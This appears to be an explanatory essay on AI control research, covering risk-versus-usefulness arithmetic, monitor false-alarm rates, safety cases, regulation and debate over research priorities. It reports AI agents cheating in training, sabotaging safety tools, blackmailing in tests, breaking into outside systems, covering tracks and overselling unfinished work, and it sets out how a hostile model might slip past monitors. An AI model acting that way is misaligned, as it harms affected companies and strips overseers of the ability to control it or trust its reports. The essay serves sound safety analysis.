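When agents cheat because a task is impossible, the developer can predict fairly well where they will cheat, and can let them give up without penalty. A schemer would choose when to act, probably when nobody seemed to be watching, so removing impossible tasks would not stop it.

Some evidence suggests that petty cheating can lead to more serious misalignment. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of an experimental model that had trained on real coding tasks. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so, according to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*. Faisal reports that further Anthropic research in August 2026 also found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misalignment. These were research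 models, and the studies don't show how often the same thing happens in released models, but they do give developers a reason to take petty cheating seriously.

Researchers have also seen models act against their instructions for reasons unrelated to finishing a task. Anthropic describes cases in which a model protected another model or tried to steer a human colleague, and earlier work found that models used blackmail in test scenarios. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. Evaluation awareness makes that progress difficult to interpret, because a model that recognised the scenario as a test would also have stopped using blackmail.

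Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured that the summer's agents were bad at hiding their traces and came to public attention while they were still far from causing serious harm. If abilities grow gradually, clumsy deception should appear before skilful deception. One of the investigators was less hopeful, and wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this major warning shot "might be the last one we get".

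Anthropic's search of its own records somewhat supports the calmer view. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as severe as the four it already knew about. But the first scan looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed misbehaviour that stayed inside the company's own systems.

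## How safety is weighed against usefulness

A developer who can't tell whether a model is hostile could refuse to use it at all. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some models and paused some training, but "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Both companies accepted some risk in return for what their models could do. Much of control research tries to improve this tradeoff between risk and usefulness.

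### Two quantities

Usefulness is the share of a model's unrestricted value that remains under safety measures. If a coding agent would finish 100 tasks a week without checks and 85 with them, its usefulness is 85 percent. A fair measure also subtracts reviewers' pay and the value lost while waiting for their reviews.

Safety is the chance that a model does no serious harm over a stated period of use. The developer has to decide beforehand which harms count as serious, because a deleted file is much less harmful than a stolen copy of the model's weights. Control researchers usually estimate safety by assuming that the model is hostile, which gives a lower figure than if they allowed for the chance that the model is honest.

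Usefulness is much easier to see than safety. A manager notices when 15 tasks go undone every week. But if a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, nearly every year looks the same with or without it. A company under pressure to save money may therefore find the safeguard easy to cut.

### The options between all and nothing

A developer who doesn't use the model is perfectly safe from it but gets no usefulness, while one who uses it without limits gets all of its usefulness and all of its risk. Carlsmith draws a similar contrast for superintelligence, where he wants people to avoid losing control to AI and also gain access to its main benefits. He calls staying safe but giving up those benefits "costly non-failure", and thinks people should accept it if necessary.

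However, giving up the benefits may not keep people safe for long, because someone else may build the dangerous system anyway. Carlsmith points out that people today are safe without the benefits of superintelligence, but the threat remains. Some of the benefits he cares about most, such as help with making the next generation of AI safe, would also reduce the danger.

Most real choices lie between not using a model at all and using it without restrictions. Suppose that unrestricted use is worth 100 and carries a 2 percent chance of serious harm, while a set of restrictions lowers the value to 85 and the risk to 0.2 percent. A third plan, in which tired staff approve every action by hand, is worth 60 and has a risk of 0.5 percent. The third plan is a bad choice because the restrictions are both safer and more useful. Economists use the term Pareto frontier for the set of options that no other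 option beats on both counts. In this example, the frontier consists of not using the model, using it with the restrictions, and using it without them.

A developer can also mix options. Suppose a very strict plan has a value of 40 and a risk of 0.15 percent, and no other single plan beats it on both counts. Giving the model only half of its tasks, under the ordinary restrictions, would have a value of 42.5 and might have a risk of 0.1 percent, which is better on both. This assumes that half the work brings half the risk. That is reasonable for accidents, but a hostile model that needs only one good opportunity to cause harm might find it in either half.

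The frontier shows which options are wasteful, but to choose among the rest, the developer needs some idea of how bad the harm would be. Better protocols can move the frontier. The 2023 paper's protocols were a small example, as they improved on simple baselines.

### What the harm would have to cost

Let *L* be the cost of the harm, in the same units as the value of the work. The expected value of each option is the value of the work minus the chance of harm times *L*:

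- unrestricted use: 100 − 0.02*L*
- restricted use: 85 − 0.002*L*
- no use: 0

Restricted use beats unrestricted use when 85 − 0.002*L* is greater than 100 − 0.02*L*. This simplifies to 0.018*L* > 15, so *L* must be more than about 833. Restricted use beats no use when 85 is greater than 0.002*L*, so *L* must be less than 42,500. Between those two figures, restricted use is the best of the three.

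| Cost of the harm | Unrestricted use | Restricted use | No use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90 | 84 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| 50,000 | −900 | −15 | 0 |

The restrictions help most when the possible loss is in the middle of the range. A developer who faces a possible loss of 5,000 can expect to gain nothing by either using the model freely or leaving it switched off. With the restrictions, the developer can expect to gain 75, so the model becomes worth using.

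The answer depends heavily on guesses. Suppose the 2 percent risk comes from a 10 percent chance that the model is hostile and a 20 percent chance that a hostile model would succeed, and that the restrictions cut its chance of success to 2 percent. Three developers agree on everything except the chance of hostility, including a loss of 5,000 if a hostile model succeeds. One who puts the chance of hostility at 1 percent should use the model without restrictions, because the expected value is 90 without them and 84 with them. One who puts it at 10 percent should restrict the model. One who is certain that the model is hostile should not use it, because even restricted use has an expected value of −15. A red team can help them agree on the chance of success, but it can do little to settle their disagreement about the chance of hostility.

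Developers may also count only the part of the loss that falls on them. If a disaster would cause a loss of 800 for the developer and 49,200 for everybody else, the developer does slightly better with unrestricted use, at 84 against 83.4. The loss for society as a whole is 50,000, and the best option is not to use the model.

Some harms are so large that putting a value on them seems absurd. A developer can instead set a ceiling on the risk and choose the most useful option below it. The developer then doesn't have to state a value for the harm, but the choice still implies one. In the example, a developer who sets the ceiling at 1 percent will choose restricted use, as would a developer who counted the harm as a loss of between 833 and 42,500.

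### When most alarms are false

Restrictions make an AI model less useful partly because people have to spend time reviewing alarms. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and an automatic check catches 95 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. People would have to review about 1,000 false alarms to find the nine or ten harmful actions that the check caught.

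Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. On average it catches 9.5 of the harmful actions, but it also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, or about 1,000. Less than 1 percent of the roughly 1,009 flagged actions are therefore harmful. At five minutes each, reviewing them all takes about 84 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work for one person.

If the check wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of harmless actions, there would be about 110 flags. Reviewers could review them all in about 9 hours, and almost 9 percent would be correct. Catching more of the harmful actions would help much less. Even if the check caught all 10, a 1 percent rate of false alarms would still leave 99 out of 100 flags false.

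Medical screening has the same difficulty. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test finds every case but also comes back positive for 5 percent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, one sick person and about 50 healthy ones will test positive, so a positive result means about a 2 percent chance of disease. Many people would guess 95 percent because they ignore the base rate, which is how common the disease is among everyone tested.

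Computer security researchers have known about this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms are the limiting factor in detecting intruders, contrary to earlier belief. In a later version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he added that the required false alarm rate may in some cases be "unattainably low". For half of the flags in the example above to be real, the check would have to wrongly flag fewer than one harmless action in 10,000.

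*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma for security staff. Acting on every alarm is expensive when real hackers are rare, but a detection system that everyone ignores is useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. Waiting makes more sense against an intruder who needs days to find anything valuable than against an AI agent that can delete a database in one step.

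A developer can reduce false alarms by making the check less sensitive, but it will then usually miss more harmful actions. Suppose cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent also lowered the catch rate from 95 to 70 percent. Reviewers would save about 75 hours, but 2.5 more harmful actions would get through, so each extra catch under the stricter setting takes about 30 hours of review. That time would be hard to justify if the typical harm were a lost file, but easy to justify if it were the theft of the model.

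Another remedy is to raise the base rate by checking only the actions that could do serious damage. If only 5,000 of the 100,000 actions could do so, and these include all 10 harmful ones, the original check raises about 59 flags. Reviewing all the flags takes 5 hours, and about 16 percent of them are real. Limiting an agent's access also helps, because an agent that can reach fewer systems has fewer actions that need checking. Erbacher and colleagues, in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, also recommend studying false alarms as closely as real ones. A reviewer who learns why harmless actions set off a check may be able to fix the check.

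When Anthropic searched its own records, a first scan for signs of internet access flagged only 1.9 percent of the transcripts, but that was still 9.2 million. Anthropic had Claude review them; people would have needed about 770,000 hours at five minutes per transcript, or a year's work for more than 380 people.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. In its August 2026 account of its safety work, Anthropic said that automated monitors had flagged flawed training tasks, but reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use too long. The reviewers made these mistakes even though flaws were not rare. During a month-long review that spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in its main training mix for problems such as being open to cheating. Reviewers would probably dismiss more real problems if they saw 99 false alarms for each one.

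### Average rates and a possible adversary

Doctors can measure how often a test finds a disease in one group of people and expect roughly the same rate in a similar group, because who gets the disease doesn't depend on the test. An average catch rate of 95 percent is similarly informative when an agent's harmful actions are accidents. But a hostile model may choose harmful actions that it expects to escape detection, and the average then no longer predicts how often they will be caught.

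The base rate is also misleading, because harmful actions may not be spread evenly. A model's copies share the same training and may well share the same aims. An average of ten harmful actions in 100,000 could therefore come from a 10 percent chance that the model is hostile and takes 100 harmful actions, and a 90 percent chance that it takes none. If the model hasn't yet acted on its aims, its past behaviour can't be used to tell whether it is hostile.

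This can make the reviewers' job easier. If the model is hostile and takes 100 harmful actions, the original check catches 95 of them and raises about 999 false alarms, so almost 9 percent of the flags mark harmful actions. A reviewer who picked 100 flags at random would have less than one chance in 8,000 of finding no harmful action. She could learn whether the model was hostile in this way in a little over 8 hours, instead of 84. The developer could then withdraw the model after a single confirmed case of sabotage.

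The calculation fails for a hostile model that takes a single, well-chosen harmful action. The check may raise no real flag, and the only rate that matters is its chance of catching that particular action, which could be almost anything even if the check catches 95 percent of harmful actions on average. This uncertainty also affects the choice between options. If a hostile model's chance of getting past the restrictions is 10 percent rather than 2 percent, the overall risk of restricted use is 1 percent. Restricted use is then better than no use only when the harm is below 8,500, down from 42,500.

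### What caution has cost

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). It did so because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first time a leading AI company publicly slowed a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns.

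On August 18, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, as were a significant number of other jobs involving Astra. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Astra wasn't delayed for long, since OpenAI published the model's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on September 3.

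OpenAI estimated that ongoing monitoring took computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models used to do their work, though the figure varied a great deal between jobs. With a fixed supply of computing, that leaves 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 83 percent, for the work. This happens to be close to the 85 in the invented example, but it doesn't account for staff or interruptions. When a likely violation of a critical security boundary sets off an alarm, OpenAI's teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity, so a false alarm can stop honest work.

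Anthropic had begun accepting delays for the sake of caution before the summer. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of cheating. In April it froze all changes to its main set of training tasks for about a month. Around the same time it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. After the July incidents it paused its riskier training tasks on unreleased models for several weeks, along with some tests of hacking ability.

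Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations in October and planned to keep it off until it could guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). The suspension probably makes some safety research harder. An agent that normally works on the live web behaves most naturally there, so a test without it is less realistic, and the model may recognise it more easily as a test. Anthropic's tests would then be safer but would teach it less about how Claude behaves in use.

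None of these reports gives a total for the usefulness lost to caution, but data that OpenAI published in September in *Research acceleration* (2026) suggest that the loss may be smaller than a list of pauses implies. Within a week of new restrictions on Astra taking effect on August 7, the computing that OpenAI's researchers devoted to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2 percent. The computing devoted to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

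The loss from restricting a model is therefore the difference in value between the work it would have done and the next best use of the same resources. A developer with a good fallback loses less by being careful. The invented example assumed that a developer who doesn't use the model gets nothing. If an older and safer model could instead do work worth 60 with negligible risk, the restricted model would add only 25, and it would be the better choice only if the harm did less than 12,500 in damage.

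### How competition raises the price

Competition can make the same restrictions more expensive. In the invented example, they cost the developer 15. Suppose a rival uses a similar model without restrictions, and the careful developer loses customers worth another 20. The restrictions now cost 35, so they are worth having only if the harm would cost more than about 1,944, up from 833. If the harm would cost 1,500, the developer no longer has a good reason to restrict the model, even though the danger is the same as before.

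The rival faces the same choice. Suppose a loss of 1,500 falls on whichever company's model causes the harm, and any customers the careful company loses go to the careless one. If both companies restrict their models, each can expect 82. If neither does, each can expect 70. If only one does, the careful company can expect 62 and the careless one 90. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better without restrictions whatever the other does, so both end up with 70 instead of 82.

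Carlsmith uses the common term "alignment tax" for the extra time and resources that safety requires. He thinks the tax only has to be low enough, given the actual competition, that nobody loses control of AI, so a careful developer doesn't have to match the pace of a completely reckless one. He also notes that almost every developer has its own reasons to avoid a disaster, so information about the risks might make a reckless company more careful. A careful company can lower everyone's tax by sharing its safety methods.

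Public statements from August 2026 show some of this pressure. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra computing that monitoring requires, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It therefore bore a cost that a less careful competitor could avoid. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't need to slow down, but it published its own list of pauses before the end of the month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. The company's chief scientist went further, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

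A company can put safety before speed in its own decisions, but it can't remove the competitive disadvantage of doing so alone. Anthropic made this distinction in its August post and called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" that would let the whole industry set its pace together. If every company restricts its models, none loses customers to a careless rival. Verification may be the hard part, because each company needs some way to check that the others are keeping their word. For example, a competitor who watched only the total computing in OpenAI's figures would have seen a dip of about 2 percent in the week when work on Astra fell by more than half.

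## How companies and governments use the idea

When a company restricts its own model, outsiders usually can't tell whether the restrictions work or are even switched on. Since 2025, researchers at AI companies and elsewhere have written a good deal about how to argue that such restrictions are adequate, but getting companies to apply them consistently has been harder.

### Two lines of defence

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published its plan for avoiding severe harm from advanced AI. In it, Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train an aligned model. This means judging the model's work accurately, even when the model is better at the task than its overseers, and training it on enough kinds of situations that it behaves well in new ones. The second is control, which limits the harm if training fails. The company monitors what the model does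 and restricts its access, much as it would with an employee who might be disloyal.

Shah and colleagues think the first line of defence could be enough in principle, but they expect it to have gaps in practice. The second line helps only if it covers some of those gaps. If a company uses the same AI system to grade a model during training and to monitor it afterwards, and that system can't recognise a certain kind of sabotage, the training won't discourage it and the monitor won't catch it.

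The two lines can also interfere with each other. Shah and colleagues warn that if a developer uses a monitor to correct bad behaviour during training, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. The model would then look better even though the monitor had become less effective. Keeping the monitor out of training avoids this problem, but the developer has to find another way to correct what the monitor finds.

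### What the plan assumes

People often make a new technology safer by releasing it in stages and fixing what goes wrong. Shah and colleagues favour this approach for many risks, but not for harms that could significantly damage humanity, because waiting for the first example would be too dangerous. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for instance, had to use theoretical analysis to rule out the possibility that a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere. However, some precautions taken before there is much evidence may turn out to be unnecessary or impractical.

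The plan depends on assumptions about how AI will develop. Shah and colleagues expected developers to keep building AI in broadly the current way, and saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level. They were very unsure when powerful AI would arrive but found 2030 plausible, so they concentrated on measures a company could quickly add to its existing methods. They also thought AI might speed up AI research, which would leave people little time to react to new problems.

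The most important assumption for control is that progress is roughly continuous. Shah and colleagues mean that AI won't make large, sudden leaps in general ability as long as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. If so, a company can test its safeguards on each new model and correct mistakes before the next one. Shah and colleagues think that if AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that could do all human work, people would very likely have missed some major problem.

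Continuity in this sense doesn't guarantee that people will have enough time. Suppose each doubling of research effort brings a similar gain in ability. If the doublings start to come every month instead of every year, each model is still one step ahead of the last, but the company has only a month to test it. Shah and colleagues accept that this could happen, and suggest that AI may then have to do more of the safety work itself.

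The plan is also meant only for AI that matches or exceeds the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves the new risks of superintelligence to future work. This is a sensible limit for a plan that relies on human red teams. However, a developer who follows the plan has to notice when a model has become too capable for it, which could be difficult if the model hides what it can do.

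### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The simplest kind that Shah and colleagues describe is an argument from inability, which holds that a model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. They thought this argument was appropriate for the models of April 2025 but might not be for much longer. By July 2026, according to Casper and Mindermann, some developers could no longer make this argument about hacking, so they need a different one.

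One option is to argue that the model is aligned. The developer might claim that training gave the model no incentive to acquire bad aims, or that researchers understand its internal workings well enough to know it will behave safely. Shah and colleagues thought that level of understanding was a long way off. The weakness of the claim about training is that a developer can't easily show the training covered every kind of situation the model will meet.

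An argument from control avoids this difficulty because it allows for the possibility that the model's aims are bad. The developer argues that if the model tried to cause serious harm, people would notice and stop it. The developer also has less to define, because it only has to specify which outcomes would be catastrophic, not everything a good assistant should do. But it must also establish several facts about the model's surroundings that an argument from alignment can leave out.

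The safeguards must cover every place where the model could do serious harm. If a company guards 19 of its 20 internal systems well, a hostile model that can tell which one is unguarded will try to do harm there.

Staff also have to act on a warning in time. If a monitor catches 95 percent of harmful attempts, and staff stop 80 percent of those before they do damage, 24 percent of the attempts succeed. A perfect monitor would lower that only to 20 percent, so the company would gain more from a faster response.

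The developer also needs a reason to trust the monitor. If the monitor is a copy of the model, it may share the model's aims. A weaker model that people trust is less likely to collude, but it may not understand everything the stronger model does.

Even a successful argument from control applies only to the arrangement that the developer has described. If a model is safe only because of its safeguards, it may become dangerous as soon as they are turned off. Its developer therefore has to keep them running, and revise the safety case when the model gets new tools or new work. An aligned model should stay aligned when somebody turns off its monitor, although it could still make mistakes and people could still misuse it.

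Shah and colleagues expect arguments based on inability or control to be insufficient for highly capable systems. They discuss several possible replacements, but all need much more research. A safety case based on control is therefore likely to be temporary, and a developer who relies on one should be working on its replacement.

### AI that oversees AI

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. They included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and staff of government AI institutes, all taking part as individuals. Control has its own chapter, alongside chapters on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and helping society cope with failures. Its inclusion is good evidence that experts in rival companies and countries consider control worth studying, but weaker evidence that they expect models to be hostile,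 because the chapter uses "control" in the wider engineering sense and also covers ordinary monitoring.

Casper and Mindermann report that nearly all leading AI systems have some form of monitoring, though its rigour varies. They warn that AI is doing a growing share of this oversight. Developers use their most capable models internally first, without outside supervision. In 2026 developers were using them throughout their organisations, including to develop new models and automate safety tests. Human staff may then struggle to understand or verify the system meant to control the models.

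Automating oversight is hard to avoid when models produce far more work than people can read. But nobody has verified that the AI overseers are aligned, so a safety case that relies on one has to include an argument for trusting it. If a second AI checks the overseer, the developer has to justify trusting that one as well. Eventually the argument has to rest on something people can check themselves, or on a model too weak to do much harm.

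Outsiders know even less about how well this works. Casper and Mindermann say that researchers still need to develop basic measures, such as how much of their AI research companies have automated and how often AI subverts oversight. They suggest secure systems for informing outside authorities about the internal uses of AI that matter most to regulators. They also discuss hardware that could confirm what a company is running without exposing its trade secrets. If that worked, rival companies could check one another's promises to slow down or restrict their models.

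The Consensus cautions against "safetywashing", or justifying work as safety research when it has no net safety benefit. Methods for overseeing very capable AI could help a company build systems that people can't reliably monitor. Control research raises the same concern, because a safeguard that makes a risky model usable also gives its developer a reason to use it.

### Safeguards that were not switched on

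At a briefing in Washington on September 29, 2026, two researchers from the policy think tank GovAI warned that companies often run their most powerful models internally without key safeguards. One of them, Alan Chan, said that internal models haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Gioino (2026) reported the warning for Fortune in *'We can't trust them completely'*.

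Chan thought that missing safeguards and too little adversarial testing were "potentially a factor" in some of the recent incidents, but he didn't name a case. OpenAI said that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic said that the Claude models that broke into three companies were running without the safety monitoring it uses on its public versions.

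Testers can have good reason to switch off some safeguards. A tester who wants to know how well a model can hack will learn little if the model refuses to try. This justifies turning off refusals, which mainly protect against harmful users, but not leaving the model unmonitored or giving it a route to the internet. A company that switches off all its safeguards together also removes its protection against a dangerous model while asking the model to do something dangerous.

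Chan also doubted that the safety tests companies publish before a release represent how they have actually used the model. This is a serious problem for a safety case based on control, which holds only under the conditions it describes. A company might have an excellent case for the public version of a model but none for the version its engineers have been using for months.

The other researcher, Sam Manning, said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks and alter the record of their reasoning. Chan called the investigators' AI tools "super, super unreliable", so people may struggle to reconstruct an incident even after they know something went wrong.

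Casper and Mindermann wrote in July that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. Later events gave some support to that view. Gioino reported that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape by its agents and paused training for the second time in three months. In October outside testers reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, and the company has since widened that monitoring.

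### What the law requires

Casper and Mindermann describe the internal use of AI as a regulatory grey area. Public rules have mostly dealt with transparency and risk assessment, and it is often unclear how they apply to a model that a company hasn't released.

As signed in September 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state summaries of these assessments, normally every three months. Developers have to report certain incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

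That duty to report has an exception for tests designed to bring out the deception. It's unclear how this exception would apply to a case like the Hugging Face incident, where the test was designed to measure hacking and the agents' deception was a surprise. The law also relies mainly on disclosure. A developer has to describe its safeguards and follow its own published framework, but the law doesn't set a standard for how well a protocol must work.

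The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess the risk of loss of control, meaning that people could no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Act's obligations apply mainly when a company places a model on the EU market, so it is less clear how they apply to a model used only inside the company.

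US federal policy could weaken state rules such as California's. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy. The framework was still a proposal in July 2026.

### Promises and proposals

The Trump administration has so far preferred agreements with companies to regulation. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

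The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Outside audits would address part of Chan's complaint if the auditors can examine the models a company uses internally as well as those it sells.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and independent evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government block risky training and limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. For example, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

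Evaluators inside a company could be especially useful for control. An outside tester who receives a finished model can study its behavior, but can't see whether the company's own engineers use it with the monitor switched off. Amodei wants the evaluators to have the kind of access employees have, which should let them check this. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators. A waiting period would also help by giving red teams time to attack the safeguards around a new model before it takes part in building its successor.

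David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejects this approach. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that in September he said developers were responsible for making AI safe and suggested that fears of harm were overblown: "I think this is becoming a panic." In December Axios reported that he had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain.

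The charge has some basis, because complying with a rule can take a much larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20 percent. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by limiting the most expensive duties to the largest developers, as California did. The rules could also make AI safer even if Anthropic benefited from them. If lawmakers leave safety to developers, the public has to rely on companies' accounts of safeguards that were sometimes switched off.

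*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic. Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) in Newsweek. The legislation's prospects may improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, although the White House may still resist.

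## Whether control research deserves priority

Few people work on AI control. *I think alignment work is more promising than control work*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, estimates that established organisations have about 750 full-time technical AI safety staff, including about 40 working on control and 180 on alignment. The post favours having about eight people on alignment for each one on control. Soon after the 2023 paper, Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argued for investing at least about as much in control as in alignment. Much of this disagreement comes from different views about which AI systems will be dangerous and how they will fail.

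### Bad research from honest machines

Wentworth begins *The Case Against AI Control Research* with a simplified future in which AI advances in two stages. The first is early transformative AI, which is roughly as capable as people and can greatly speed up research. The second is superintelligence, which he thinks will very probably kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody first solves some hard technical problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

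Control researchers hope that early AI will do much of this work. A hostile early AI might cause a disaster instead, and Wentworth considers it sensible to put the chance that early AI schemes successfully at 2 to 20 percent. But he thinks most of the danger comes from the stronger AI that follows, so the most important thing about early AI is the quality of its safety research.

The disaster he considers most typical involves no deception. A company asks its AI how to make a superintelligence safe, and the AI produces "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company can't test the answer by building a superintelligence, because a failed test could kill everyone. Its safety staff have only worked on weaker AI and don't spot the mistake, so the company goes ahead.

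Wentworth gives several variations. The AI may flatter the researchers with clever arguments that their favourite ideas will work. If they ask it to criticise its own proposal, it may reassure them with an argument that has a fatal gap. Somebody may examine the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, but that won't make its research any better.

In practice, control research deals almost entirely with deliberate deception by early AI. Wentworth concludes that if most of the danger comes from unintentionally bad research, control does little to reduce it. He doesn't think it helps to assume more intermediate generations of AI, since each would still have to solve the safety problems of the next.

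One commenter objected that people would know an AI could do better than slop once it had made testable discoveries in physics or biology. Wentworth replied that the same AI could do excellent work in those fields and still produce slop about alignment. Training rewards correct answers where people can check them, but elsewhere it can reward answers that suit the evaluators' biases, as with Christiano's party planner.

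Control researchers themselves have provided some evidence for this. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and say they have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. The post draws on its author's experience rather than measurements, but it describes roughly the behaviour that Wentworth feared.

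### Where Shlegeris disagrees

Shlegeris thought the post described control's main limitations reasonably well, but he found it "very unconvincing" as a reason to spend less than about 20 percent of safety research effort on control. Twenty percent of 750 people would be 150, nearly four times the estimated 40.

He thinks that stopping early AI from escaping or massively sabotaging research is so plainly useful that sceptics should have to show why scheming isn't a problem. He admitted he hadn't justified a figure in detail, which would require forecasting, for example, whether escaped AIs might push developers into building an uncontrollable superintelligence they would otherwise have avoided.

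The two also disagreed about how easily people could catch a lie. Shlegeris suggested asking an AI a question that would take a person eight hours to answer, having it explain its reasoning, and then asking again in different words, because it would struggle to repeat the same lie. Wentworth replied that a clever liar would choose a natural mistake, which is easy to repeat. An AI trained to please experts might also repeat the experts' own mistake. Asking twice would therefore catch an arbitrary lie more reliably than a plausible error.

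About eight months after the post, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but hadn't argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth had suggested that people might catch schemers just by reading their written reasoning, or that the AIs might not cooperate well enough to succeed.

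Events in 2026 count somewhat against both suggestions. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents did cooperate in the attack on Hugging Face, though clumsily. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that people are quickly losing the ability to monitor models, according to the newsletter *AI 185 preference cascade*. But the agents were trying to get high test scores, so the incident doesn't show that early AI will scheme in the way Shlegeris fears.

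### Survival in two stages

A commenter on Wentworth's post illustrated his two stages with hypothetical risks of catastrophe, 10 percent from early AI and 99 percent from superintelligence. Humanity has to get through both stages, so its chance of survival would be 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9 percent. Removing the early risk would raise this to only 1 percent. With the early risk unchanged, cutting the later risk from 99 to 98 percent would double the chance of survival to 1.8 percent.

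If *p* is the early risk, removing it multiplies the chance of survival by 1/(1 − *p*). For Wentworth's range of 2 to 20 percent, that is a factor of 1.02 to 1.25. If the later risk is 99 percent, removing it would multiply the chance of survival by 100.

The commenter nevertheless disagreed with Wentworth's conclusion. He or she assumed that a billion dollars would roughly double the odds of survival in either stage. Spending it on control would cut the early risk from 10 to 5 percent and raise the overall chance of survival to 0.95 percent, while spending it on alignment would cut the later risk to 98 percent and raise the overall chance to 1.8 percent.

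Alignment is 18 times better value on these figures, but control still looks cheap. With about 8 billion people alive, raising the chance of survival by 0.05 percentage points would save 4 million lives in expectation, at $250 each. The commenter would therefore fund both. This is a good answer for a donor with billions to spend, but it is less useful to a researcher who can take only one job.

The better choice also depends on how dangerous each stage is. Doubling the odds of survival raises a survival chance of *s* to 2*s*/(1 + *s*), a larger proportional gain when *s* is small. So if a given effort would double the odds in either stage, it does more good in the more dangerous one.

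| Early risk | Later risk | Survival with no extra effort | Survival if early odds double | Survival if later odds double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
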